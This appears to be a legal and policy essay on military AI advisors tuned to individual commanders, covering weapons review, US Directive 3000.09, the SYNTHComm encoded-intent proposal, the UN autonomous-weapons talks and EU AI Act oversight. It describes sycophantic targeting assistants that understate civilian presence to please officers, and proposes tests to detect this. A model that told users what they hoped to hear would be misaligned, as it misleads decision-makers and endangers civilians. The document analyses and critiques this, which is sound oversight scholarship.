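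Article 82 does not make legal advisers institutionally independent. According to the ICRC, it allows a state to place them solely under the commander they advise, or under both that commander and the defence ministry's legal department. Under the second arrangement, an adviser whose opinion is unwelcome to the commander can turn to the legal department.

Article 82 does require a standard from outside the commander. The ICRC reads it as demanding that advisers have adequate legal expertise. An adviser who merely predicted what the commander would consider proportionate would be failing at the job, even while fully under the commander's authority. In this respect, the article requires some independence of values on questions that the law settles. Software tuned to the commander could not provide that independence. The ICRC also assumes that advisers are human, since it describes them as civilians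 or soldiers who teach and train assistants.

Legal advisers are thus a safeguard against an assistant that has absorbed a commander's tolerance for civilian deaths, but they are much less useful against one that has absorbed the commander's factual beliefs. In the warehouse example, a lawyer reading the assistant's summary would see a store of rockets with no civilians inside and would correctly advise, on those facts, that the strike was lawful. To catch the mistake, the lawyer would have to read the underlying reports or question the intelligence staff directly, and a headquarters that adopted the assistant to save time may not have left time for this.

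## Weapons review and US Directive 3000.09 when a tool changes with its user

A commander's duties under Article 57 arise with each attack. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must also examine a weapon much earlier, when they develop or buy it and nobody yet knows who will use it or against whom. The government lawyers and engineers who approve the weapon assume that it will behave in the field as it did when they examined it. That assumption is safe enough for a rifle, but software that adapts to its user may behave differently for every officer.

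### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The relevant law includes the protocol and any other rule that binds that state, so a state that has joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines must reject a new anti-personnel mine that a non-member might approve.

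The duty falls on the state, not on the manufacturer or the officer who receives the weapon. A state that imports a weapon has to satisfy itself that it can use the weapon lawfully, even if the seller's government has already reviewed it. The article does not specify which officials carry out the review, what tests they run or whether anyone else sees the result. No international body checks their work, and relatively few states have disclosed that they run regular reviews.

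More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The United States, Israel and India have not, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law imposes the same duty on them. The Pentagon has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s, so the question matters less for the United States than it otherwise would.

Reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use. They do not have to foresee every misuse, since a soldier can use almost any weapon unlawfully. Adjustable software makes it harder to distinguish expected use from misuse. If the software includes a setting that allows unlawful levels of civilian harm, a commander who selects it is using the product as designed.

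### Is an advisor a means or method of warfare?

A program that ranks targets on a screen for an officer to choose from is harder to classify than a missile, which is plainly a weapon. The protocol defines neither "means" nor "method".

Lawyers who want such programs reviewed can argue that the drafters added "means or method" to "weapon" to cover more than weapons, since the words would otherwise be pointless. The ICRC's commentary reads the phrase broadly, to include how forces use their weapons. On that reading, however the software is classified, an army adopts a new method when it starts using software to draw up its target lists and approving them in seconds.

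They can also argue that reviews are meant to prevent unlawful harm, and that a program that regularly mistakes ambulances for troop carriers endangers the people in the ambulances as much as a missile with a faulty seeker would. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, makes a similar argument about US policy, saying that the lethal decision is made in the software that commands a drone, not in the drone.

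Opponents reply that a means of warfare is something that inflicts harm, and advice harms nobody until a person acts on it. Maps, binoculars and weather forecasts also influence attacks, and states do not send them for legal review. Article 36 suits objects with fixed effects, such as a laser designed to blind, better than it suits information, which a commander can use well or badly. Article 57 already regulates what that commander does. Review could also be impractical, because developers may update software every few weeks, and lawyers who had to review each update would either delay useful fixes or approve them unread.

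The argument from purpose seems stronger for tools that nominate or rank targets. A state could review software whose output normally determines which people or objects an officer considers attacking, and exclude software that forecasts the weather. Some tools would be hard to classify, but it is also sometimes hard to tell whether a piece of equipment is a weapon.

Mirroring weakens the main argument of opponents of review, which relies on a separate human judgement between the advice and the attack. But it also lets them argue that software adds no danger if it recommends only what its commander would have ordered anyway, and that Article 36 reviews don't cover commanders. This argument is reasonable for one commander with an accurate copy, but much less convincing if the copy is inaccurate or an army gives it to fifty junior officers.

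### When a new user makes a different tool

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons and does not mention modified ones. The ICRC takes it to cover modifications too, including changes to what an existing weapon does. Whether fitting a tool to a new user counts as a modification depends partly on how the tool adapts.

Refitting DARPA's triage software can mean changing only a few numbers in the alignment target, so a state could fairly claim that it had modified nothing. But retraining a model on a commander's past decisions produces, each time, a model that the reviewers have never seen. The hardest case is a chatbot that picks up from a conversation what the officer hopes to hear, because nobody has changed a setting or retrained anything, so there is no modification to send for review.

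Reviewers can approve an AI advisor for a range of commander profiles only if they have tested that range. The best argument against a fresh review is that armies already use adjustable weapons. Reviewers approve all of an artillery fuze's settings at once, so a crew can switch from an air burst to a delayed one without another legal review. That works because engineers know what each setting does, whereas nobody can reliably predict from a commander's profile what a language model will recommend in an unfamiliar case.

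A sensible rule would therefore require a new review whenever the user's profile falls outside the range the reviewers examined, even if the officer is the same and only the profile has drifted. A change of officer would not require one if the new profile fell within that range.

### Testing 625 versions of one tool

A tool with four attributes, each with five settings, has 625 possible profiles. Reviewers would need 62,500 runs to test every profile on 100 scenarios.

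At 30 seconds a run, one computer would finish in about three weeks. Human review is the main constraint, because a lawyer who spent five minutes judging each result would need more than 5,200 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Each additional attribute multiplies the number of runs by five. The everyday moral questions that Adams and colleagues used have 117,649 possible targets and would need almost 12 million runs.

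Reviewers could cut the number of profiles in two obvious ways.

| What the reviewers test | Profiles | Runs with 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Every profile | 625 | 62,500 |
| Three permitted settings for each attribute | 81 | 8,100 |
| Only the lowest and highest setting of each attribute | 16 | 1,600 |

Limiting the permitted settings saves work and prevents some of the worst outcomes. A targeting tool could let commanders be more cautious about civilian deaths than the law demands, but never less. The limits have to be part of the software, because a tired commander could still choose extreme settings that a manual only discourages.

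Testing only the extreme profiles takes fewer tests but can miss unlawful choices. The nearest-match triage method, for example, chooses the option closest to the commander's target. If a scenario has one lawful and one unlawful option, and such a tool picks the lawful one at all 16 extremes, it will also pick the lawful one for every profile in between. With three options, passing at every extreme no longer guarantees this. Suppose the options score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on a single attribute, and only the middle one is unlawful. The tool picks the first option for a target of 0 and the third for a target of 1, so it passes at both extremes, but it picks the unlawful option for a target of 0.5.

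The same design allows a better shortcut, because every profile uses the same set of scores. If each of the 100 scenarios has four options, a lawyer has to judge 400 options, which takes about 33 hours at five minutes each. A program can then calculate which option each of the 625 profiles would choose in each scenario and list every profile that ever chooses an unlawful one. Reviewers could check all the profiles in about a week. They could not do this with an assistant that writes free text, or with one that an army keeps retraining on a commander's decisions.

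For those tools, reviewers could approve the fitting process instead. They would specify what data may go into a profile, who may change it, and which tests a newly fitted version must pass before anyone uses it. The army would run the tests automatically at each fitting and block any version that failed. This seems the most practical answer for software that changes often, but its effectiveness depends entirely on the tests. If they check only for unlawful recommendations, they would pass an assistant that makes none but tells every officer that the building is clear.

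Reviewers could test for that kind of agreement by putting each scenario to the assistant twice, once in the words of an officer who expects an empty building and once in the words of one who expects an occupied building. The evidence would be the same both times, so a different answer would show that the assistant was following the officer. With 100 scenarios, the test would take only 200 runs for each version of the assistant.

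### The Pentagon's own rules

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive's central requirement is that designers allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...".

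The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each shot. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The human judgement may therefore lie in deciding to activate the weapon for a certain time and in a certain area. The directive does not ban any type of weapon. The legal site Lawfare calls the belief that it does a widespread misperception, and explains that the policy determines which systems need an extra layer of review.

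That extra layer is senior review, in which two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that a legal review has taken place. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

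Many weapons are exempt. The most important exemption is for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Exemptions also cover some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at incoming objects. These weapons must still go through testing and legal review.

The directive is much more specific than Article 36 about changes to a weapon. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" and take it outside what the officials approved. Loading a new commander's profile would probably not meet this test, unless "algorithms" includes the numbers the algorithms use. Retraining the software on a commander's decisions comes much closer to meeting it.

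The testing rules set a lower threshold. After a weapon's initial operational testing, any further change requires appropriate testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. The Pentagon's operational test office can also order separate testing of each new or revised "operating state", which the directive defines as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A commander's profile is a list of four numbers, which is a vector in mathematics, so on a literal reading all 625 profiles in the example could be operating states. The drafters more likely had in mind states such as searching or armed, but a tester who wanted to examine new profiles could cite this definition.

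The legal review requirement is the broadest, because the armed services must arrange a review of any intended "acquisition, procurement, or modification", even if the modification is not substantial. Commanders must also use a weapon consistently with its design, testing and certification, so choosing a profile outside the tested range would arguably breach the directive.

### Software that only recommends

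Few of these rules apply to a targeting assistant on a headquarters computer. The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems", which also leaves out triage software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore conclude that it does not cover tools that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action.

The directive's semi-autonomous category includes weapons that use autonomy to identify potential targets, point them out to an operator and prioritise selected targets. The directive requires the Pentagon to test a missile system that does these things, but it may not apply if a separate program does them and passes the results to the missile crew, even though the crew could be looking at the same list.

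Rosen and Anderson-Samways reject the presumption that, because such tools shape the use of force without carrying it out, they preserve human judgement. They do not show that the directive's drafters left the tools out on that basis, but the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons reflects a similar idea, since it relaxes senior review when a person selects the target. They object that the software narrows the choices before the person chooses. A mirroring assistant narrows them partly according to the commander's own preferences, so the commander may never see the option that would have prompted a second thought.

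They want the Pentagon to update the directive to require operators to carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage, and the department to keep logs and readable records of the AI's reasoning. They would also require legal review of decision-support tools, treating the tools as a "means or method of warfare". The United States would then review these tools as a matter of policy, even if the legal dispute over Article 36 remained unresolved.

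Their proposals on testing are less helpful against mirroring. They list sycophancy as a failure, and their example is a tool that understates expected civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. Yet they also want evaluations to measure how faithful these tools are to their operators' intent, and an assistant that told officers what they wanted to hear might do well on a carelessly designed test of this. The two aims are compatible only if "intent" means what the operator is trying to achieve, not what the operator believes about the building. An evaluator would have to give the assistant facts that make the operator's plan look worse and check that it reports them.

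CSIS proposes to broaden the directive differently, by defining an autonomous weapon system as any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. The proposal responds to real changes, since the Pentagon made Palantir's Maven Smart System a formal programme in March 2026. But the definition would still exclude an assistant whose recommendations need an officer's approval, because a person intervenes. Classing such assistants as semi-autonomous weapons would at least subject them to the testing and legal review rules, though not to senior review.

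### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a memorandum President Trump issued in June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so this section describes the 2023 version. The memorandum also requires a review of the directive every year, which should suit fast-changing software better than the ten-year gap between the first version and the 2023 one.

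The memorandum aims to speed up adoption and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It does not tell the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision-support tools. In a letter that month, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent friendly fire involving autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations, and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the existing directive. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how its reviewers treat a change of settings.

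The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill in June that would put the directive's review process into law and spell out what human judgement involves, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to record the data and logic behind target selection and maintain a database of failures and near misses.

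The records would be the most useful of these against a mirroring advisor. An officer with the power to stop a system may never use it, because the system keeps proposing what the officer already wants. Records of the logic might show an investigator that a tool gave two commanders different advice on the same evidence, if they included the profile the tool was using each time.

### Independence in the two regimes

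Neither Article 36 nor Directive 3000.09 requires an advisor to be independent of the person it advises. An assistant that always agreed with its commander could pass an Article 36 review if a commander could still use it lawfully. But an assistant whose errors were somewhat independent of the commander's would do better in a proper review. Reviewers would measure how often a targeting assistant missed civilians, and a strong tendency to agree with officers who hoped a target was valid would raise that rate.

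Parts of the directive favor systems that match their user. Before approving an autonomous weapon for development, officials must verify that it will keep its attacks within limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions" and that the way it selects targets accounts for risks to non-targets in line with those intentions. This makes sense for a weapon, which should not depart from its commander's priorities. Applied to an advisor, the same test could favor a system that closely copies the commander.

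The directive's ethical principles require "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". Sycophancy could count as unintended bias, because nobody asks for it. A commander's high tolerance for civilian deaths is harder to describe as unintended if it was measured and loaded into the software on purpose.

The June memorandum goes further towards fitting AI to its user. It requires national security AI to be "steerable", meaning that people can shape its internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Because this second provision covers only companies, it protects commanders from the vendor but does not restrict a headquarters that retunes its own assistant.

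In the US system, commanders cannot approve their own autonomous weapons, because the senior officials, lawyers and testers who review the weapons are separate from the users. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the operational test office's funding by two-thirds, which would leave fewer people to test versions fitted to particular commanders.

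People remain responsible for a strike. The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates a covered weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, and the memorandum keeps commanders accountable at every level. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also propose that the Pentagon designate one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generated or recommended the target. For a tuned assistant, the file should probably also name whoever approved the profile, because a captain may sign for a strike recommended by software that a contractor tuned to a colonel.

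## The proposal to encode a commander's intent in the software

*Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes that armed forces deliberately fit software to one commander, which would give Pentagon reviewers reason to worry. Elise Annett and James Giordano, who work at the US National Defense University, think people cannot otherwise control AI that acts faster than they can follow. Their model, SYNTHComm, is mainly meant for systems that act, such as groups of armed drones, but the same settings could also steer an assistant that only recommends.

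### Why final approval may come too late

Annett and Giordano call the rule that no machine may use lethal force without human approval "as obvious as it is wrong". Suppose an AI system manages twenty drones along a front. For an hour it decides which roads to watch, which sightings to follow up and where to keep the armed drones. Then it finds a vehicle and requests an officer's approval for a strike. By then the system has already made most of the decisions that matter. The officer can refuse, but cannot pick a target that the system never looked for or use a drone that is now 40 kilometres away.

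Asking for approval at every earlier step would solve this but give up the speed that made the AI attractive. Annett and Giordano instead propose building the commander's preferences into the AI from the start, so that they guide every step.

Directive 3000.09 contains no such rule, but Annett and Giordano's objection applies to any rule that relies on a final yes or no. Critics of mirroring also distrust such approvals, but they want the machine's advice to be more independent of the person it advises, while Annett and Giordano want the software to encode more of the commander's intent.

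### What the formula does

SYNTHComm would translate a commander's intent into constraints, weights and "context-responsive control regimes". A constraint might forbid strikes outside a certain area, and a weight might set how much speed matters relative to the risk to civilians. A control regime might give the system less freedom near a town.

The formula borrows from signal processing, in which engineers describe a sound as a mixture of low and high frequencies. Annett and Giordano describe an AI agent's behaviour in the same way, with A(*f*) as the agent's activity at each frequency *f*. The low frequencies are things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and the high frequencies are quick reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, W(*f*), sets how strongly each frequency counts, given the mission's priorities and the acceptable risk. Applying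 W to A produces S(*f*), the system's actual behaviour. If the weighting works by multiplication, as in an audio equaliser, then S(*f*) = W(*f*) × A(*f*). A weight of 1 leaves a component unchanged, and a weight of 0.5 halves it.

An example shows how such a filter could affect a decision. Suppose a drone adds up points for and against a strike and attacks if the total is above zero. A standing order to destroy rocket launchers adds 5 points. Two things have just changed. The launcher is about to drive away, which adds 3 points, and a family has arrived, which subtracts 9.

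| Weight on fast-changing reasons | Standing order | Launcher leaving | Family arriving | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +5 | +3 | −9 | −1 | Hold fire |
| 0.5 | +5 | +1.5 | −4.5 | +2 | Strike |

A commander might give less weight to fast-changing reasons to stop the drones from chasing every new sighting, but this would also give less weight to the family's arrival. The filter sorts reasons by how quickly they change, which has little to do with how much they matter. Annett and Giordano could reply that a constraint, such as a ban on striking within 200 metres of civilians, should protect the family. That would work, but the protection would then come from the constraint, and the formula would add little.

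Much of the model is still a sketch. Annett and Giordano clearly state that authority should lie in designing and calibrating the system, and no longer in approving single actions. They do not explain how to measure the frequency of a decision such as choosing a target, or how to turn an instruction like "be careful near the town" into values of W. They report no prototype and no test. In the main text, S means the system's realised behaviour, but in the diagram's caption it means "supervisory constraints". They are also working on adding fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the risk is high" can be partly true, so that control could shift by degrees between person and machine. DARPA's triage software, with its measured attributes and distance calculation, is a much more concrete example of preferences turned into code.

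The human's part in SYNTHComm has also shrunk quickly. In September 2025, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) called for immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets. It said that the ability to assess proportionality "exists solely within human reasoning", and it accepted the delay that waiting for approval would cause. In April 2026, *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) still had mandatory human checkpoints at set levels of escalation, but now counted "upstream design authority" as meaningful involvement. The May article does not mention the checkpoints and offers encoded intent as an alternative to stopping for human input. It gives no evidence that software had become able to assess proportionality in the meantime.

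### The case for a commander's mirror

The formula is weak, but the idea behind it has considerable merit. Software that ranks targets has to trade speed against ammunition, and the safety of friendly troops against that of civilians. If the commander does not set these trade-offs, an engineer or a vendor will have set them, perhaps without noticing.

Writing instructions in advance also gives the commander time to think. An officer asked to approve a strike may have seconds, whereas a commander writing instructions the evening before can consult a lawyer and change their mind. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives", which people would write before deployment, and lists sufficient time to deliberate among the requirements for a legitimate decision to kill.

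Wood (2025) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people can have meaningful control of a system without steering or watching it while it acts, by setting the parameters of its use, limiting where they deploy it, and tying each deployment to a particular human decision. Armies already rely on something similar among people. A lieutenant who loses radio contact is supposed to act on the captain's stated intent, and few would say the captain has lost control of the platoon.

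The usual objection to mirroring is that the decision-maker may mistake the AI's agreement for a second opinion. This objection is weaker here, because a commander who has written the drones' instructions expects them to comply. A drone that applied its own standard for how many civilian deaths were acceptable would be much more alarming than one that applied its commander's.

### An order that goes out of date

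In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a way to test whether encoded intent amounts to control. They start from "guidance control", an idea from the debate about free will that links responsibility for an action to the capacity to respond to reasons. They then derive two conditions that any autonomous system must meet to remain under meaningful human control.

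Their "tracking" condition requires a system to be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. It does not require anyone to operate the system directly. A system that faithfully copied its commander's priorities would seem to meet the requirement about reasons almost by definition. It could still fail the requirement about facts, because the facts keep changing after the priorities are set.

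Suppose that on Monday a commander sends armed drones to destroy rocket launchers in a valley over the next 48 hours. The residents fled a week ago. With a lawyer's help, the commander encodes two instructions in the software. The drones must give speed a high priority, because the launchers are firing at a field hospital, and they may carry out a strike only if it is expected to kill no more than two civilians. The commander expects about 15 launchers, perhaps one of them with civilians nearby, and therefore at most about two civilian deaths in the whole operation.

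On Tuesday, fighting closes the road south. Several hundred residents return and shelter in farm buildings, many of which are close to hidden launchers. The drones find 15 launchers, 12 of which have civilians nearby. Striking each of those 12 is expected to kill two civilians. Every strike is within the limit, but together they are expected to kill 24 civilians.

The drones would fail the tracking condition if they could not detect people, or if the software assumed, as the commander did on Monday, that anyone left in the valley was a fighter. If the software counts the civilians correctly, it responds to the facts and weighs them exactly as the commander asked, so on a literal reading it meets the condition. But the commander chose the limit of two for a nearly empty valley. A commander who knew about the returning families would probably have stopped the operation, or told the drones to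 wait until the launchers moved away from the farms.

A defender of the theory could say that the relevant reasons are the ones the commander would have on Tuesday. In that case the software fails the condition even though it copied every instruction correctly. On either reading, following stated preferences is not enough. The software would also need the commander's reason for choosing that limit, or someone would need to update it to show that the order no longer applied.

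A person approving each strike might not have done better at first, since each request would have shown the same estimate of two deaths, which seemed acceptable. But by the third or fourth request, most officers would probably have asked why there were so many people in an evacuated valley.

The commander could guard against this by encoding the assumptions along with the limits. The drones would stop and request a human decision if they detected people returning to the villages, or if the expected deaths across all strikes exceeded a set total. The order could also expire after six hours unless someone renewed it. These checks resemble the checkpoints that Annett and Giordano proposed in April, and would bring a person back when their judgement was most likely to differ from the version stored in the software. The rest of the time, the drones could work at full speed. If jamming blocked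 a request, they would have to hold fire. The safeguard would still miss any assumptions the commander did not know they were making.

In Annett and Giordano's May article, by contrast, influence shifts from supervisory control to autonomous response as conditions become more dynamic. This would give the software the most freedom when its instructions were most likely to be out of date.

### Tracing and the responsibility gap

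The second condition, "tracing", requires that the system's actions can always be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. That person must understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Encoded intent can fail this condition by splitting the knowledge between two people. The commander knows the valley but may not know how a weight of 0.5 on fast-changing reasons will affect what the drones do there, and the engineer who chose that weight has never heard of the valley. One remedy is a rehearsal, in which staff run the settings through several dozen invented situations, including one where the residents come home, and show the commander what the drones would do in each. If the drones struck 12 farms in a simulation, the commander would presumably change the settings.

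Philosophers worry about tracing because of responsibility gaps, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. The argument for expecting such gaps in war is that the software cannot be punished or feel remorse, the engineers did not know where the army would use it, and the commander did not choose to hit those 12 farms. On this last point, the campaign group Article 36 writes in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) that when a weapon works from a general profile of its targets, its user "does not choose, or even know" which specific targets it will strike. Everyone involved can then truthfully deny having made the decisive choice.

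Supporters of encoded intent can reply that it makes authorship clearer. An officer who approves a strike in 20 seconds usually leaves no record of why, whereas a commander who encodes preferences leaves a dated file with specific limits, which investigators can compare with what happened. The developers or testers are probably at fault if the drones exceeded a limit, and the commander who approved the limit is at fault if it was indefensible from the start.

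The valley is a harder case because the drones followed the file, and the file was reasonable on Monday. The file shows who wrote the limit, but that person is not automatically to blame for consequences nobody could foresee. Investigators would have to establish who knew on Tuesday that the residents were returning, and whether that person could have withdrawn the order. An army can close most of this gap in responsibility by naming an officer to keep the encoded intent up to date. Command responsibility would not close it, because it covers only human subordinates.

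Annett and Giordano accept that responsibility must extend to the "architecture" that produces decisions, including its constraints and the way the army validates them. This could make more people answerable or let each of them blame the others. Annett and Giordano warned in the first part of *Losing the Loop* that as authority moves into design and authorisation, it spreads across designers, commanders and operators, and attribution becomes less clear. The May article does not explain how SYNTHComm would avoid this.

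### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have argued over similar questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and booby traps. Its members decide by consensus. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

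A late draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. States should provide it through several measures:

- A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Effects that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control, with limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements.
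- Mission parameters that the system cannot significantly modify without human intervention.
- A way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it disables or destroys itself.
- A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects.

On 1 September, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch asked states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control" (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). When the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the adopted report the following week, he referred to "control and human judgment", according to a transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In that phrase, "human" describes only "judgment". This could suit Annett and Giordano, because they describe control as "an architectural property of the system".

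At the same meeting, Austria complained that important paragraphs were missing and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The earlier drafts are therefore better evidence of what negotiators meant by human judgement than of the terms they finally agreed on.

On 21 November 2026, the convention's members gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law was enough. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise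 a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

### Would preferences set beforehand count as judgement?

A weapon that encoded a commander's preferences would still fall under these rules. Under the December 2025 draft, a weapon that identifies, selects and engages targets without an operator's intervention is autonomous even if a person set the target parameters. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair added in September that choosing a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, differs from giving a system a class of targets and letting it find individual targets. The drones in the valley had an order to attack launchers in general, so they would be covered.

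Preferences set beforehand would then count as part of the required judgement. A commander decides several of the listed measures in advance, such as the area and the duration, and the draft calls for judgement and control across a weapon's whole life cycle. Hours before the group adopted the report, Türkiye said it understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had "previously authorized", and not to require constant direct control. Russia went further and argued that states should decide for themselves what form control takes.

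Such preferences would probably not be enough. The people responsible must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects. The commander could do that on Monday, when the valley was empty, but by Tuesday the same order no longer met this requirement, although nobody had changed the settings. The draft also ties human judgement to proportionality and precautions in attack, which both depend on who is near the target at the time.

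The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) offered a partial answer to orders that go out of date by proposing to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A tank stays a military objective, but a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be back in ordinary service by the time a weapon strikes it. The restriction would prevent many mistakes about the target, but not the ones in the valley, where the launchers were military throughout and only their surroundings changed.

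The measure on mission parameters creates a dilemma for SYNTHComm. If W stays fixed, the system keeps to the commander's choice but may apply it in a situation the commander never imagined. If the software adjusts W to the context, as Annett and Giordano intend, it may be modifying its own mission parameters, which the December draft says it must not do significantly without human intervention. Software that stops and asks a person avoids this dilemma. A state could instead argue that the commander had already intervened by approving the rule for adjusting W. Türkiye's interpretation would support that argument, but it would let a single approval cover adjustments that nobody had foreseen.

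None of these drafts requires an advisor independent of the commander. If anything, they favour an advisor that faithfully mirrors the commander, since the aim is for a weapon to do only what responsible people intended. The December draft calls for measures against automation bias and unintended bias, but a commander's deliberately encoded tolerance for civilian deaths is neither kind of bias. Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the draft's definition when a person must approve each attack.

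The draft states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and it requires states to ensure individual accountability and investigate incidents. It does not settle whether the commander or the engineer should answer for a badly translated instruction. Investigators could work that out only if they could reconstruct what the settings did. Earlier wording required a weapon's effects to be traceable and explainable to the people responsible for its use. Human Rights Watch objected to the removal of that wording in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026). By July the draft report again included a similar requirement, now covering how the weapons operate, and the ICRC urged states to keep it.

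## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act describes the person in the loop in more detail than the military rules do, but it mostly governs civilian software. Article 2(3) excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes or operates it. The Act therefore does not cover targeting assistants, or drones that carry a commander's encoded intent.

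The word "exclusively" matters for software that could have both military and civilian users. If a civilian hospital adopted triage software from DARPA's In the Moment programme, the exclusion would no longer apply, and the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, also lists exam scoring, credit scoring and CV-sorting software for recruitment as high-risk uses.

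### What Article 14 requires

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use, according to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify ones for the deployer to put in place.

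Article 14(4) then lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
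- (e) intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. It can largely decide how to organise its own staff. Neither article requires the overseer to be someone other than the person whose decisions the system learned from.

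### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it in July because technical standards and national authorities were late. Articles 14, 15 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the wording of the three articles.

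Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If one unit of a model is sold in time, later units are also exempt, provided the design stays the same.

This could matter a lot for mirroring software. A vendor might start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 that adapts to each recruiter who uses it. Each adaptation would change what the tool recommends but arguably not its design, so a private employer could keep adapting it to new recruiters for years without Article 14 applying. A regulator could reply that the preferences a tool has learned are part of its design, and the Omnibus does not settle the question.

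Until late 2027, the Act's AI literacy duty, which already applies, is the closest thing to a rule about what overseers must know. The Omnibus softened this duty too. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level.

### The only bias the Act names

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions. To their knowledge, no earlier EU law had explicitly named a cognitive bias. Overseers are also prone to other biases, including confirmation bias and algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate.

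Laux and Ruschemeier found very little in the drafting history to explain the phrase, which was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021. An opinion from the European Parliament referred to experiments and warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, but the final recitals contain no such explanation.

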